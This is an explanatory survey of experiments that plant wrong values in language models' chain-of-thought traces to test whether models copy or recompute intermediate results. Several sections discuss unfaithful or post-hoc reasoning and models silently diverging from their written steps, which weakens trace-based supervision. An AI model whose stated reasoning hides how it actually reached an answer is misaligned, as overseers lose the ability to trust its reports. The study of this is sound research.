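# Copying or recomputing: do language models rely on the intermediate results they have already written?

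## What it means to copy or to recompute a value already written

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one of them, and repeats the process on the longer text. Such a model usually does better on arithmetic of several steps if it writes out its work before answering. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the intermediate results of long additions and program runs in a "scratchpad", and the models did far better than when they had to answer in one pass. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) got sufficiently large models to write such steps without extra training by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. Researchers still use their term, chain of thought, for these steps, and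 also call the steps a model writes for a particular problem its trace.

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives 9 pens away and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, and a model is asked how much money the shop takes. A typical trace is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 9 = 27, then 27 × 2 = 54. The second step needs 36, a value the model has already written. The model copies if it uses the written 36, either by repeating it or by feeding it into the next operation. It recomputes if it derives 36 again from the question or from earlier operands (the numbers that go into an operation). As long as the trace is correct, both produce the same text, so a reader can't tell which one the model did.

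A model that copies carries an early error into everything after it. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that count records scattered through a long text. It treats a written enumeration as N steps that each fail independently with probability γ, which gives an accuracy of about (1 − γ)^N. A 1% failure rate per step barely affects a short solution but lowers accuracy over twenty steps to about 82%. A model that recomputes can avoid some of this decay, but its written steps are then weaker evidence of how it reached the answer, so reading them is a less reliable way to supervise it.

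### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or digits. The four models in Merin (2026), *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, give each digit its own token, so 36 is two tokens.

The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text so far. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the newest token.

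Information passes between positions through attention. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the operation as follows. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and at position i a head adds to the hidden state the sum

Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W, over all positions j ≤ i,

where x(j) is the state at position j from the layer below, W is a matrix that the model learned in training, and a(i,j) is a weight that depends on how well the states at i and j match. The weights at each position add up to one. After attention, a feed-forward block transforms each position's state by itself.

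This sum runs over both the question and the model's own earlier output, so a number the model wrote is as accessible as one the user typed. The sum excludes later positions, so a token can affect the hidden states at its own position and after it, but not those before it. Changing one number in a trace therefore leaves every earlier hidden state the same.

### Where a needed value can come from

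When the model has to subtract 9 from the number of pens, it can copy the 36 from the written token, recompute it from the operands 3 and 12, or take it from earlier hidden states that already hold the product in some form.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to do long multiplication digit by digit, then replaced single numbers in its written steps. In one example they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model's result for 8493 × 7 moved from 59451 to 59471. Adding two to the carry added two tens to the result, so the model had used the carry much as a program uses a variable. The edit doesn't show how the model arrived at the carry in the first place. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written steps more generally as working like the state of a computation, which holds what the next stage needs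 but doesn't record how the previous stage went.

In one case from the same experiments, the model did not use the written value. Zhu and his co-authors changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1000. The next digit in the trace changed as it should, but the result of the sub-step did not. When the multiplier is 1, the model seems to copy the other factor directly from the text instead of using the digits it has just worked out.

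Models ordinarily go back to the question in the middle of a trace. In the counting task of Shan and colleagues, certain attention heads put most of their weight on the next record in the original text just before each new item of the list. Merin has a more precise result on operands, although the model answered those problems without writing steps. Each problem had two linked equations, the first giving a value b and the second combining b with another digit. Merin replaced all the hidden states at the five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer with states from a partner problem. If the model had worked out b and carried its value forward, the answer should have changed to match the partner's b. It did so in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at an operand's own token changed the answer as predicted in 88–90%. So the model went back to the operands when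 it needed them, though Merin does not rule out that a faint version of the final answer forms before the model writes it.

Hidden states can also carry a value that never appears in the text. Models are known to prepare information at one position and use it at later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compare two explanations: training might push the model to compute things that are useful only later, or the things that are useful now might also happen to be useful later. In ordinary language modelling, their results lean towards the second explanation, though larger models show more of the first. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a named city lies. The country never appears in the text. Swapping the part of the hidden state that encodes the country for the same part from another prompt produced the other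 country's capital 79 percentage points more often than swapping a random part did.

These sources are hard to distinguish inside the network. Every token that Merin varied, even a colour word in an irrelevant added sentence, left a detectable trace in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A state that appears to encode the product 36 may therefore encode only the factors 3 and 12.

A model can also use both the question and its written steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes attention heads that fetch interim results from the model's earlier output. It also describes a study of a Llama-2 model in which a direct route from the question ran in parallel with the written steps, and the two merged only in the later layers.

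### Planting a wrong number

Copying and recomputing produce the same value when the trace is correct, so experimenters replace a correct value with a wrong one (a planted error) and look at what the model does next. For example, they might change the first line of the pens trace to 3 × 12 = 38.

| What the model writes next | Answer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 38 − 9 = 29, then 29 × 2 = 58 | 58 | Copying |
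| 36 − 9 = 27, then 27 × 2 = 54, with no comment | 54 | Recomputation, by way of a silent recovery |
| A remark that 3 × 12 is 36 and not 38, then 27 and 54 | 54 | Explicit correction |
| Anything else | 60, say | Neither |

In a silent recovery, the model gives the right answer after a planted error without mentioning the error. In an explicit correction, it states that the value is wrong and replaces it. The last row matters because an answer of 60 is wrong but does not follow from 38, so counting it as copying would overstate how often the model copies. Unexpected numbers in a trace may only mean that the altered text disrupted the model's calculation.

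Sometimes the number a model writes doesn't match its arithmetic. For example, it might write 38 − 9 = 27, which repeats the planted 38 but gives the correct result for 36. One such line could be an ordinary subtraction mistake. If the same mismatch appears across many problems with different numbers, subtraction mistakes become a poor explanation, and the model was not computing with the number it wrote.

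The answer 54 also doesn't show whether the model recomputed 3 × 12 or used a 36 it had already computed. Hidden states depend only on the text up to their position, so planting 38 doesn't change the state at the equals sign, from which the model would have written 36. Later positions can still attend to that state. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reports, from experiments on synthetic arithmetic, that models mostly work out an intermediate result after the chain has begun, not while they process the question. A leftover 36 is therefore more likely to be stored at the equals sign than in the question. The model would write 27 in either case, so an experiment that scores only the text counts both as recomputation.

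It also matters which number the experimenter changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in numbers that appear correctly earlier in the text from errors in numbers that the trace introduces for the first time. If the trace has 3 × 14 instead of 3 × 12, the model can correct the error by copying the 12 from the question, which takes no arithmetic. If the trace has 38 instead of 36, the model has to multiply again or find the product in a hidden state, because 36 appears nowhere earlier. Yee and colleagues also checked by hand that each error would change the final answer if the model followed it. Had the question been whether the shop takes more than 50 dollars, 54 and 58 would both give "yes", and the trial would not show whether the model had followed the error.

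Telling silent recovery from explicit correction is harder than the table suggests. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sort continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation, which correspond to silent recovery, explicit correction and following the planted error. They had a language model do most of the labelling, then tried four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. One reason is that a model can rework a step in writing, and reject the wrong result along the way, without announcing a mistake. Whether the model followed the error is a much more reliable label: two human annotators who each went through 500 continuations agreed on it every time. It is also the more useful label here, since silent recovery and explicit correction both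 mean that the model did not simply accept the planted value.

Models also make mistakes of their own in one step and correct them in a later one without acknowledging them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) call these restoration errors in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

### The next step and the final answer

Studies of copying often merge two questions. One is whether the next step uses a written value as an operand, for example whether a model that has written 38 uses it in the subtraction that follows. The other is whether the final answer repeats the last number in the trace, which concerns the readout, the last stage, when the model turns a finished trace into an answer. A model could use written values at every step and still recompute its answer at the end, or ignore them along the way and then repeat the last number.

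Copying and recomputing are easy to confuse in the pens example. Suppose the model continues from 38 to 29 and 58, then answers 58. The 29 is good evidence that the model used 38 as an operand. The answer adds very little evidence, because 58 is both the correct consequence of 38 and the last number written. Now suppose the experimenter changes 36 to 38, leaves 27 and 54 in the later lines, and asks only for the answer. If the model answers 54, it may only have repeated the 54 already written, even though the answer looks like a silent recovery.

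Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, draws this distinction between writing the steps and reading out the answer, and found small models repeating a wrong final number even though the steps before it were right. Liu warns that a test that alters the intermediate steps but keeps the final number will underestimate how much the model could still have computed. Jia and Mu avoid this problem by cutting the trace off directly after the altered step and making the model continue from there, which leaves no finished answer to repeat. They also don't ask for the answer in a separate turn of the conversation, because the model could then solve the problem again from the question.

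## Planting a wrong value and letting the model continue

Applied in full to the pens problem, the planted-error experiment has five steps.

1. Ask the question and keep a trace that reaches the right answer: 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27, 27 × 2 = 54.
2. Replace one value with a wrong one, say 36 with 38, and work out the answer that a copying model would then give, which is 58.
3. Delete everything after the edit, so that 27 and 54 are gone.
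4. Give the model the question and the shortened trace as if it had written the trace itself, and let it continue. This is called prefilling.
5. Compare the new answer with 58 and with 54, and count any other answer separately.

The follow rate is the share of trials that end in 58, the answer that follows from the planted value. This is a known-target test because the experimenter works out the 58 beforehand and counts only changes to that exact answer. A careful experimenter also cuts the unaltered trace at the same place and lets the model continue, since models sometimes fail to finish a correct solution.

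The text between the edit and the answer needs its own scoring rules. Jia and Mu's labelling instructions count a continuation as self-correction if it computes with the right value, even when the text never mentions the error. They count a trial as a bypass if the model follows the error for a while and then reaches the right answer through a second mistake that cancels the first.

### Continuing the trace or asking again

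Chat models receive a conversation as alternating turns, with markers for where each one starts and ends. If the altered trace stops in the middle of the model's own turn, the most likely next text is the next line of the calculation. The experimenter can instead show the whole edited trace, close that turn and ask for the answer in a new one. The model can then solve the problem again from the question, so a right answer in the new turn is weak evidence of whether it would have used the 38 in the subtraction.

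*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) directly compares the two placements by cutting a trace at some point and adding the same short text either inside the model's turn or as a new user turn. The new turn led to a substantially higher success rate. The paper attributes this to the model treating a short insertion after a long stretch of its own output as more of the same reasoning, but a user turn as an outside instruction. The inserted text was meant to make the model reconsider, not to mislead it, so the result supports the contrast between the protocols but doesn't measure how often the model follows a planted wrong value under either one.

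Some experiments keep the whole trace but edit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite 50 correct traces for each model-dataset pair. GPT-5 made small changes, such as negations and swapped words, so that the trace implied a wrong conclusion, and it left out any sentence that the tested model could have repeated as its answer.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) started from cases in which a model gave the right final answer after corrupted reasoning. Such cases still occurred, especially with larger models, when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. The models were therefore not just going back to the question, but they may still have been recomputing, because a trace usually repeats its operands. For example, the line 3 × 12 = 38 contains everything needed to work out 36.

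### Two experiments from 2023

Leo Gao ran an early version of the continuation protocol in 2023. GPT-4 first solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and Gao kept the traces that ended in the right answer. In each trace, Gao changed one randomly chosen number by at most 3 and had the model regenerate everything after it. GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 68% of cases, although nearly every answer should have been wrong if it had strictly followed its written steps. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained as a chat assistant and was shown two worked examples, reached the right answer in 63% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 33%.

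One explanation is that GPT-4 could solve such easy problems without the steps it wrote. Gao tested this on only the problems that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer immediately but right when it wrote out its steps. GPT-4 still recovered from the planted value in 65% of them. Gao concluded that language models sometimes ignore parts of their written reasoning, and that larger models seem to do so more often.

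Not all of the recoveries come from recomputation. Gao altered any number in the trace, including some that the model could copy again from the question. A value may also appear in several places. As Gao pointed out, a model that looks at all of them and uses the most common one will hardly react when one changes, even though it depends heavily on what it has written. Gao also did not check whether the wrong answers matched the answer that the altered number implied, so the 32% of trials that GPT-4 got wrong are only an upper limit on its follow rate.

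A few months later, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, planted whole sentences. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from school science to algebra. A typical trace had about four sentences. A second model rewrote one of them to include a mistake, the assistant regenerated everything after it, and a new user turn asked for the single most likely answer. This design combines the two protocols, because the model continues the trace from the error but gives its final answer in a separate turn.

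Lanham and her co-authors plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the mistake in the trace. They summarised each task by the area above this curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. The area ranged from 0.07 on the easier set of school science questions to 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The model answered 96% of those science questions correctly with or without written steps, whereas on AQuA the steps raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. Lanham and her co-authors infer that when the answer rarely changes, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. They suggest that models rely more on their steps when they can't do the task without them.

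In their worked example, the question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model multiplied correctly and got 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. Lanham and her co-authors describe this as picking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer. The model clearly used the wrong number in its continuation, but its final choice doesn't follow from that number.

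Other features of the design push the scores up or down. The model sampled the rest of each trace afresh, so some answers would have changed even without a planted mistake. The rewriting model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have been valid tests. Lanham and her co-authors also note that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers.

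They also suspected that models without assistant training might depend more on text they had already written, since their training only rewards likely continuations. In line with this, Gao's base version of GPT-4 recovered less often than the chat version (63% versus 68%), but with 100 problems per setting, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Exact targets in multiplication and path sums

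Neither of these experiments compared the new answer with the one that the planted error implied. Zhu and colleagues did, using the small Qwen model they had trained to write out long multiplications. They also trained it on a second task. The model receives a grid of numbers and has to find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right that has the largest sum, moving only right or down. The usual method is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Here the trace is a second table, in which each entry is the best sum that any path can have on reaching that cell:

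best(i, j) = max(best(i − 1, j), best(i, j − 1)) + number(i, j).

In one example, the top row of entries starts with 15, 20 and 79, and the next row starts with 56. The grid value for the entry after 56 is 61, so that entry is max(20, 56) + 61 = 117. Every entry depends on the entries above it and to its left, so the model needs each value again after writing it.

When Zhu and his co-authors trained the model to answer directly, without a written trace, it began to struggle at products of two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, its accuracy was close to perfect. They then removed words such as "carry" from the multiplication traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, and accuracy did not drop. They concluded that the traces mainly serve to store intermediate results. But a model might need a stored result and still check it against the operands, and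 only a planted error can test whether it does.

They planted one wrong number in each of 9,999 products of two four-digit numbers. The replacement had as many digits as the original and, if it had more than one, the same first digit. They cut the trace there, let the model finish, and checked the output against a simulation of the correct consequence. It matched in 7,383 cases, or 74%. They sorted the 2,616 failures by type, leaving out one malformed trace:

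| Type of failure | Cases | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,291 | Skipped the written digits in an easy multiplication, usually by 0 or 1 |
| Addition | 767 | Added up the partial products wrongly |
| Reconstruction | 496 | Wrote a partial product that conflicted with its digits |
| Copying | 6 | Carried a partial product wrongly into the addition |
| Other | 56 | |

Zhu and his co-authors use "shortcut" to mean a quicker route to a result that leaves some written values unused, as in the earlier case of 7967 × 1000. Shortcuts account for about half the failures and are the main reason the success rate is lower on multiplication.

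In an addition error, the model may have used the planted value and then added incorrectly. In a reconstruction error, it may have returned to the original factors or simply made a mistake. The model therefore did not use the planted value in at least 13% of all trials (the shortcuts), or in about 18% if every reconstruction error is counted with them.

The 74% also combines two kinds of copying. In some trials the altered number was the final product on the last line of the trace, so those trials test only whether the model repeats that number as its answer.

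Zhu and his co-authors report a clearly higher success rate for path sums than for multiplication. Path sums have no easy sub-problems that a model could solve with shortcuts, but the scoring may also have raised the success rate. In the example grid, changing the entry 141 in the top row to 149 alters several later entries, but the final sum remains 498 because the best path avoids the changed entry. If such a trial counts as a success whenever the final sum matches the simulation, a model that ignored the edit would also pass.

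The strongest evidence of copying in these experiments comes from changing the carry from 2 to 4, because the model could easily have recomputed that 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a carry of 2. But Zhu and his co-authors tested a single small model, which they had trained on up to 90,000 examples of each problem size in exactly this format. It had learned to build each line from the previous ones, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of how a general model would solve an unfamiliar problem.

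### Accuracy lost after a wrong sum

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 general-purpose models the first steps of GSM8K solutions and asked them to finish. In one condition, they changed the result of a random equation, for example to 9 × 4 = 15. Each model completed 100 problems both from the correct steps and from the altered ones. Accuracy was on average 18 percentage points lower with the altered steps.

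| Model | Accuracy from correct steps | Accuracy after a wrong sum | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 58 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 56 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 35 | 36% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | 29 | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | 25 | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | 8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 | 7% |
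| Average of all 13 | 96% | 78% | 18 | 19% |

The distinction matters most for Ministral 3B, which initially solved only 80% of the problems and lost nearly three quarters of those. The average is also a poor guide to any single model, because the first five models in the table account for almost nine tenths of the total loss. The other eight lost about 4 points on average, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored one point higher with the wrong sum than without it.

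These losses give only an upper limit on how often each model followed the planted errors. If following a planted error always changes the answer, Gemma 3 4B followed at most 61% of them, because it answered the other 39% correctly, and GPT-5.2 followed at most 8%.

The printed examples show models responding to the altered line in different ways. In one problem a boy has 42 + 14 buttons, and the altered line gives 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, the answer that follows from the error. In another, the altered line was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo, replaced it with 33 and got the right total. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution, then worked everything out again and reached the right answer without identifying the error.

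Those replies also show how the setup differs from prefilling. Gemini and Mistral Large both refer to "the partial solution", as if it were someone else's work. Aravindan and Kejriwal took the opening steps from the dataset's solutions rather than from each model's own traces, and a model may rely more or less on its own unfinished reasoning than on reasoning it was given. A random result such as 9 × 4 = 15 is also easier to spot than most errors models make themselves.

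In another condition, Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the correct equation and added a sentence after it saying that the problem's author thought the result was some other number. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, compared with 18 when the wrong number replaced the right one. Most models kept using the correct value when both were in the trace. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing the result in an early step by 1 or by 10 can also substantially lower the final accuracy of models trained to reason at length.

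### When a fixed rule gives the answer

In a word problem, the model has to choose its next operation as well as carry it out, so a wrong answer can have many causes. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, removed most of that freedom. They had models write an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, from which a fixed rule gives the answer. Any edit to the structure then has exactly one correct consequence. They tested 12 open models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four tasks:

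- **Chemistry grading.** The model marks six to eight checklist items for a student's answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true.
- **Fact-checking.** The model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".
- **Table checking.** The model writes a formal query that tests a statement against a table, and the verdict is the query's result.
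- **Code execution.** The model lists the values of the variables at each line of a short program, then gives the program's output.

One of their code examples works much like the pens problem. The program adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, the model correctly wrote y = 4 and answered 8. Somov and his co-authors changed the line to y = 7 and prefilled the model's turn up to the words "Final Answer", so the model only had to supply a value. An answer of 14 means the model used the written 7, while 8 suggests that it ran the program again or kept its earlier result. Unlike Zhu's model, this model wrote no further steps in which it might have reacted to the change.

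Averaged over the 12 models, the answer matched the edited structure in 58% of grading trials, 55% of fact-checking trials, 48% of table trials and 30% of code trials. These follow rates pool edits that planted errors with edits that removed them. Some results were far from the averages. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched the edited checklist in 83% of grading trials but the edited trace in only 17% of code trials. Before any edit, its code answers had agreed with its own traces 74% of the time, so agreement between a trace and an answer is weak evidence that the model got the answer from the trace.

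Somov and his co-authors attribute the contrast to the other information available to the model. A grade is hard to guess without adding up the checklist, but a model can compute a program's output directly from the program, which is still in the prompt. They conclude that the stronger code models were bypassing the trace. This is consistent with their scores, which count only matches with the edited structure. We can't tell from those scores how many of the other answers were the program's true output and how many were wrong.

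Their headline measure is the gap between how often a model agrees with its own structure and how often it agrees both before and after the edit. The gap averaged about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks, but it needs careful interpretation because by construction it can't be negative, and any slip after the edit widens it. On the table task, the models agreed with the edited query more often (48%) than with the one they had written themselves (29%).

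#### Correcting a wrong structure and falsifying a right one

When a model had written a correct structure, Somov and his co-authors falsified part of it, and when it had written a wrong one, they replaced it with the correct version. In one grading example, they changed one item in a correct checklist from true to false, and the grade fell from 7 to 6, as it should. In another, the model had marked four items as true but given a grade of 6, so it was not following its checklist even before the edit. With the corrected checklist, which had two true items, it answered 2.

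Most models followed falsified structures more often than corrected ones. The difference was clearest in grading and table checking, and smallest in fact-checking. If models used the question to check what they had written, they should follow corrections more readily, because a corrected structure agrees with the question and a falsified one conflicts with it. Somov and his co-authors conclude that editing a structure is more effective at disrupting an answer than at repairing one.

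However, corrections apply only to problems where the model had failed, and falsifications only to problems where it had succeeded. On a problem it misunderstood, a model that works from the question will probably repeat its mistake, and it may also be worse at applying the rule to a structure it couldn't produce itself. So part of the asymmetry could come from the difficulty of the problems. A cleaner comparison would falsify and correct structures for the same problem.

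#### Handing the rule to a tool

To find out whether models were ignoring the structure or failing to apply the rule, Somov and his co-authors gave eight of them a tool that applied the rule, so the model only had to pass it the structure. In most cases the gap shrank to less than 3 points. They take this to mean that much of the apparent failure came from difficulty in carrying out the rule. For code, they conclude instead that the tool blocked the shortcut of running the program directly.

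The tool makes the task much easier in another respect, because passing on a checklist only requires repeating text already in the context. The result shows that models can copy a written structure when the format requires it, but not that they rely on one when they could work out the answer another way.

Telling the models to trust the structure over everything else had mixed effects. For Qwen3-235B, the share of trials in which its answer agreed with the structure both before and after the edit rose from 70% to 86% in grading but fell from 10% to 1% in fact-checking. Training on pairs of answers, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, worked better overall. For Qwen-3 8B, it raised that share from 52% to 73% in grading but left it at about 30% in fact-checking.

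### Which follow rates can be compared

| Experiment | Task | Models | Edit | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | School word problems | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Any number in the trace, by up to 3 | At most 32% and 67% |
| Lanham and colleagues | Eight multiple-choice sets | One 175-billion-parameter assistant | One sentence | Not measured; about 7% to 52% of answers changed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Four-digit multiplication | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | One written number | 74% |
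| Zhu and colleagues | Path sums | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | One table entry | Higher than for multiplication |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | School word problems | Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 | The result of one equation | At most 78%, 61%, 39% and 8% |
| Somov and colleagues | Grading, fact-checking, table checking and code | Average of 12 open models | Part or all of the structure | 58%, 55%, 48% and 30% |

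The safest comparisons are within a single experiment. Somov's four rates come from the same models and protocol, so the difference between grading and code reflects the tasks. Zhu's 74% is also an exact-match rate, but it comes from a model that was trained on the task and could write out the remaining steps, so the gap between 74% and 30% doesn't show a difference between models.

Gao's limits and those of Aravindan and Kejriwal are roughly comparable, since both concern GSM8K problems with one altered number. Two design differences matter especially for small models. Gao counted only problems that the model had first solved, while Aravindan and Kejriwal counted all of them, so the limit for Ministral 3B includes problems it would have failed anyway. Gao also altered numbers that the model could restore from the question, which should lower the limit. Lanham's scores aren't comparable with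 any other row, because they record only whether an answer changed, not what it changed to.

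## What decides whether a planted error is followed: difficulty, position and kind of error

When Aravindan and Kejriwal planted wrong sums in school word problems, GPT-5.2 followed at most 8% of them and Ministral 3B up to 78%. Stronger models followed fewer, so much of the difference between models may come from how hard the problems are for each one. Jia and Mu tested this idea on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B with three sets of questions: GSM8K, which contains word problems; MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from psychology to abstract algebra; and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which mixes logic puzzles, language tasks and arithmetic with long expressions.

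They measured difficulty by the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BBH. They kept the 7,691 questions that Gemma answered correctly in three or more steps. They edited one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each trace, cut the trace there and let the model continue. This produced 21,238 usable continuations. The table gives the share they classed as error propagation, meaning the model went on to a wrong answer.

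| Edit | What changes in the step | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | One number, such as 2 to 7 | 8.6% | – | – |
| Operation swap | One operator, such as + to − | 2.6% | – | – |
| Confidence injection | A wrong answer, stated with certainty | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Wrong elimination | The right answer ruled out | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversed logic | A conclusion turned into its opposite | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
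| False analogy | A misleading comparison added | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Premise contradiction | A fact denied | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| All edits | | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Each of the five text edits led to a wrong answer 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BBH than on MMLU, so the choice of edits doesn't explain the difference between the two collections. All MMLU questions have four options and received the same edits, but the rate rose from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 52.2% in college mathematics. Gemma's ordinary accuracy in these subjects was 93% and 36%, respectively. Jia and Mu regard this comparison as their cleanest evidence that difficulty matters.

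The MMLU results are only indirect evidence about whether models rely on values they have written. In one example, the edit replaces a correct sentence about mitochondria with the claim that the answer is clearly B, the Golgi apparatus. This claim is a conclusion, and no later step needs it as an operand.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three collections and had higher propagation rates: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. The pattern did not hold in the same way for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The distilled model's ordinary accuracy was only 38.5%, 52.4% and 20.2%, yet its propagation rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute these low rates to a habit of self-checking acquired in training. They edited only the numbered steps that the model wrote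 after its long initial reasoning, so it may also have been able to take the right values from that earlier text.

### What the labels can and can't support

Jia and Mu classified 45.3% of the continuations as silent bypass, 26.9% as self-correction and 27.8% as error propagation. Among the continuations that did not propagate the error, the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0%, when the labelling instructions defined bypass strictly, to 89.2%, when they defined correction strictly.

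One BBH continuation shows why the instructions matter. The planted line gave not(True) as True. Gemma then wrote "not(True) and False = False and False = False", which uses the right value and never mentions the error. Under the instructions behind the main results, this counts as a correction, because the model overrode the error by calculating. Under the strict-correction instructions, it counts as a bypass, because nothing in the text shows that the model noticed the error. Both descriptions fit the text. In arithmetic the model nearly always recovers in this way, so a small change in the definition moves thousands of continuations from one category to the other.

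Jia and Mu count a continuation as propagation if its final answer is wrong, and they sent only the remaining continuations back to the judge, so the propagation rate couldn't change in this test. The label therefore doesn't depend on how the judge reads the text, but the constant rate doesn't show that the label is correct.

In a separate check, labels from the two human annotators in the first section agreed with the strict-correction instructions 84% of the time and with the instructions behind the main results 63% of the time. The annotators labelled as silent bypass 86 of the 119 continuations in their sample that were classed as self-correction in the main results. The 26.9% figure for self-correction is therefore probably much too high.

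They also found errors in the propagation label on BBH. Of 35 BBH continuations that an automatic rule had marked as wrong, 14 had reached the right answer, usually because the answer-extraction program had picked up a stray "A" from the text. On a small random sample, the annotators counted 6 propagations in 25 BBH continuations, where the automatic labels gave 11. They counted 4 in 27 on MMLU and none in 8 on GSM8K. The three collections kept the same order, but the difference between 6 in 25 and 4 in 27 could easily be due to chance. The true BBH propagation rate is probably well below 40.9%.

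A wrong answer may also differ from the one the edit implies. Jia and Mu did not use a known-target test, so they also counted cases where the edit only confused the model as propagation, and such confusion is probably more common on hard questions. They did measure the share of tokens introduced by the edit that reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K it was 38% when the answer was wrong and 27% when the model bypassed the error. On BBH it was 1.7% and 0.8%, which is very little text to base a conclusion on. As with Gao's experiment, the propagation rates are best read as upper limits on how often the model followed the error.

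The labels also limited what Jia and Mu could learn from probes, small classifiers trained to predict the outcome from Gemma's hidden states just before, at and just after the edit. A probe sorted continuations into the three categories with 99.9% accuracy when the labels came from simple keyword rules, but with 75.0% accuracy when they came from the judge. The keyword labels depended partly on the type of edit, so the probe had largely learned to recognise the edit. A probe for error propagation alone reached 86.2%, but it could have gained some of that accuracy by recognising difficult questions.

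They then tried to change the outcome by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model generated text. A single direction had no measurable effect. With eight directions added at the highest strength, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error switched to another outcome. The probes therefore predict the outcome fairly well but don't identify what determines it.

### Difficulty or the kind of edit

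In the main experiment, Jia and Mu used numerical edits only on GSM8K, the easiest dataset. To separate the effect of edit type from that of difficulty, they rewrote the text edits to assert a wrong number and ran them on GSM8K. They also applied numerical edits to harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic, a BBH task in which the model evaluates long expressions with brackets.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
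|---|---|---|
| Number or operator changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edit | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The 3.9% and 64.5% rates are for the same kind of edit, so the sixteenfold increase comes from the task. Text edits had only slightly more effect on GSM8K, so the low rate there is not specific to numerical edits.

However, the kind of edit makes a large difference on multistep arithmetic, where numerical edits led to wrong answers 46 percentage points more often than text edits. A changed number enters the next calculation, whereas a sentence asserting a wrong answer may not affect the calculation. On the other two BBH tasks that involve calculation, numerical edits led to wrong answers less often than text edits. The rates were 18.9% for numerical edits and 22.6% for text edits on evaluating true-or-false expressions, and 16.2% and 24.2% on counting objects. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number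 is mostly irrelevant noise in these two tasks.

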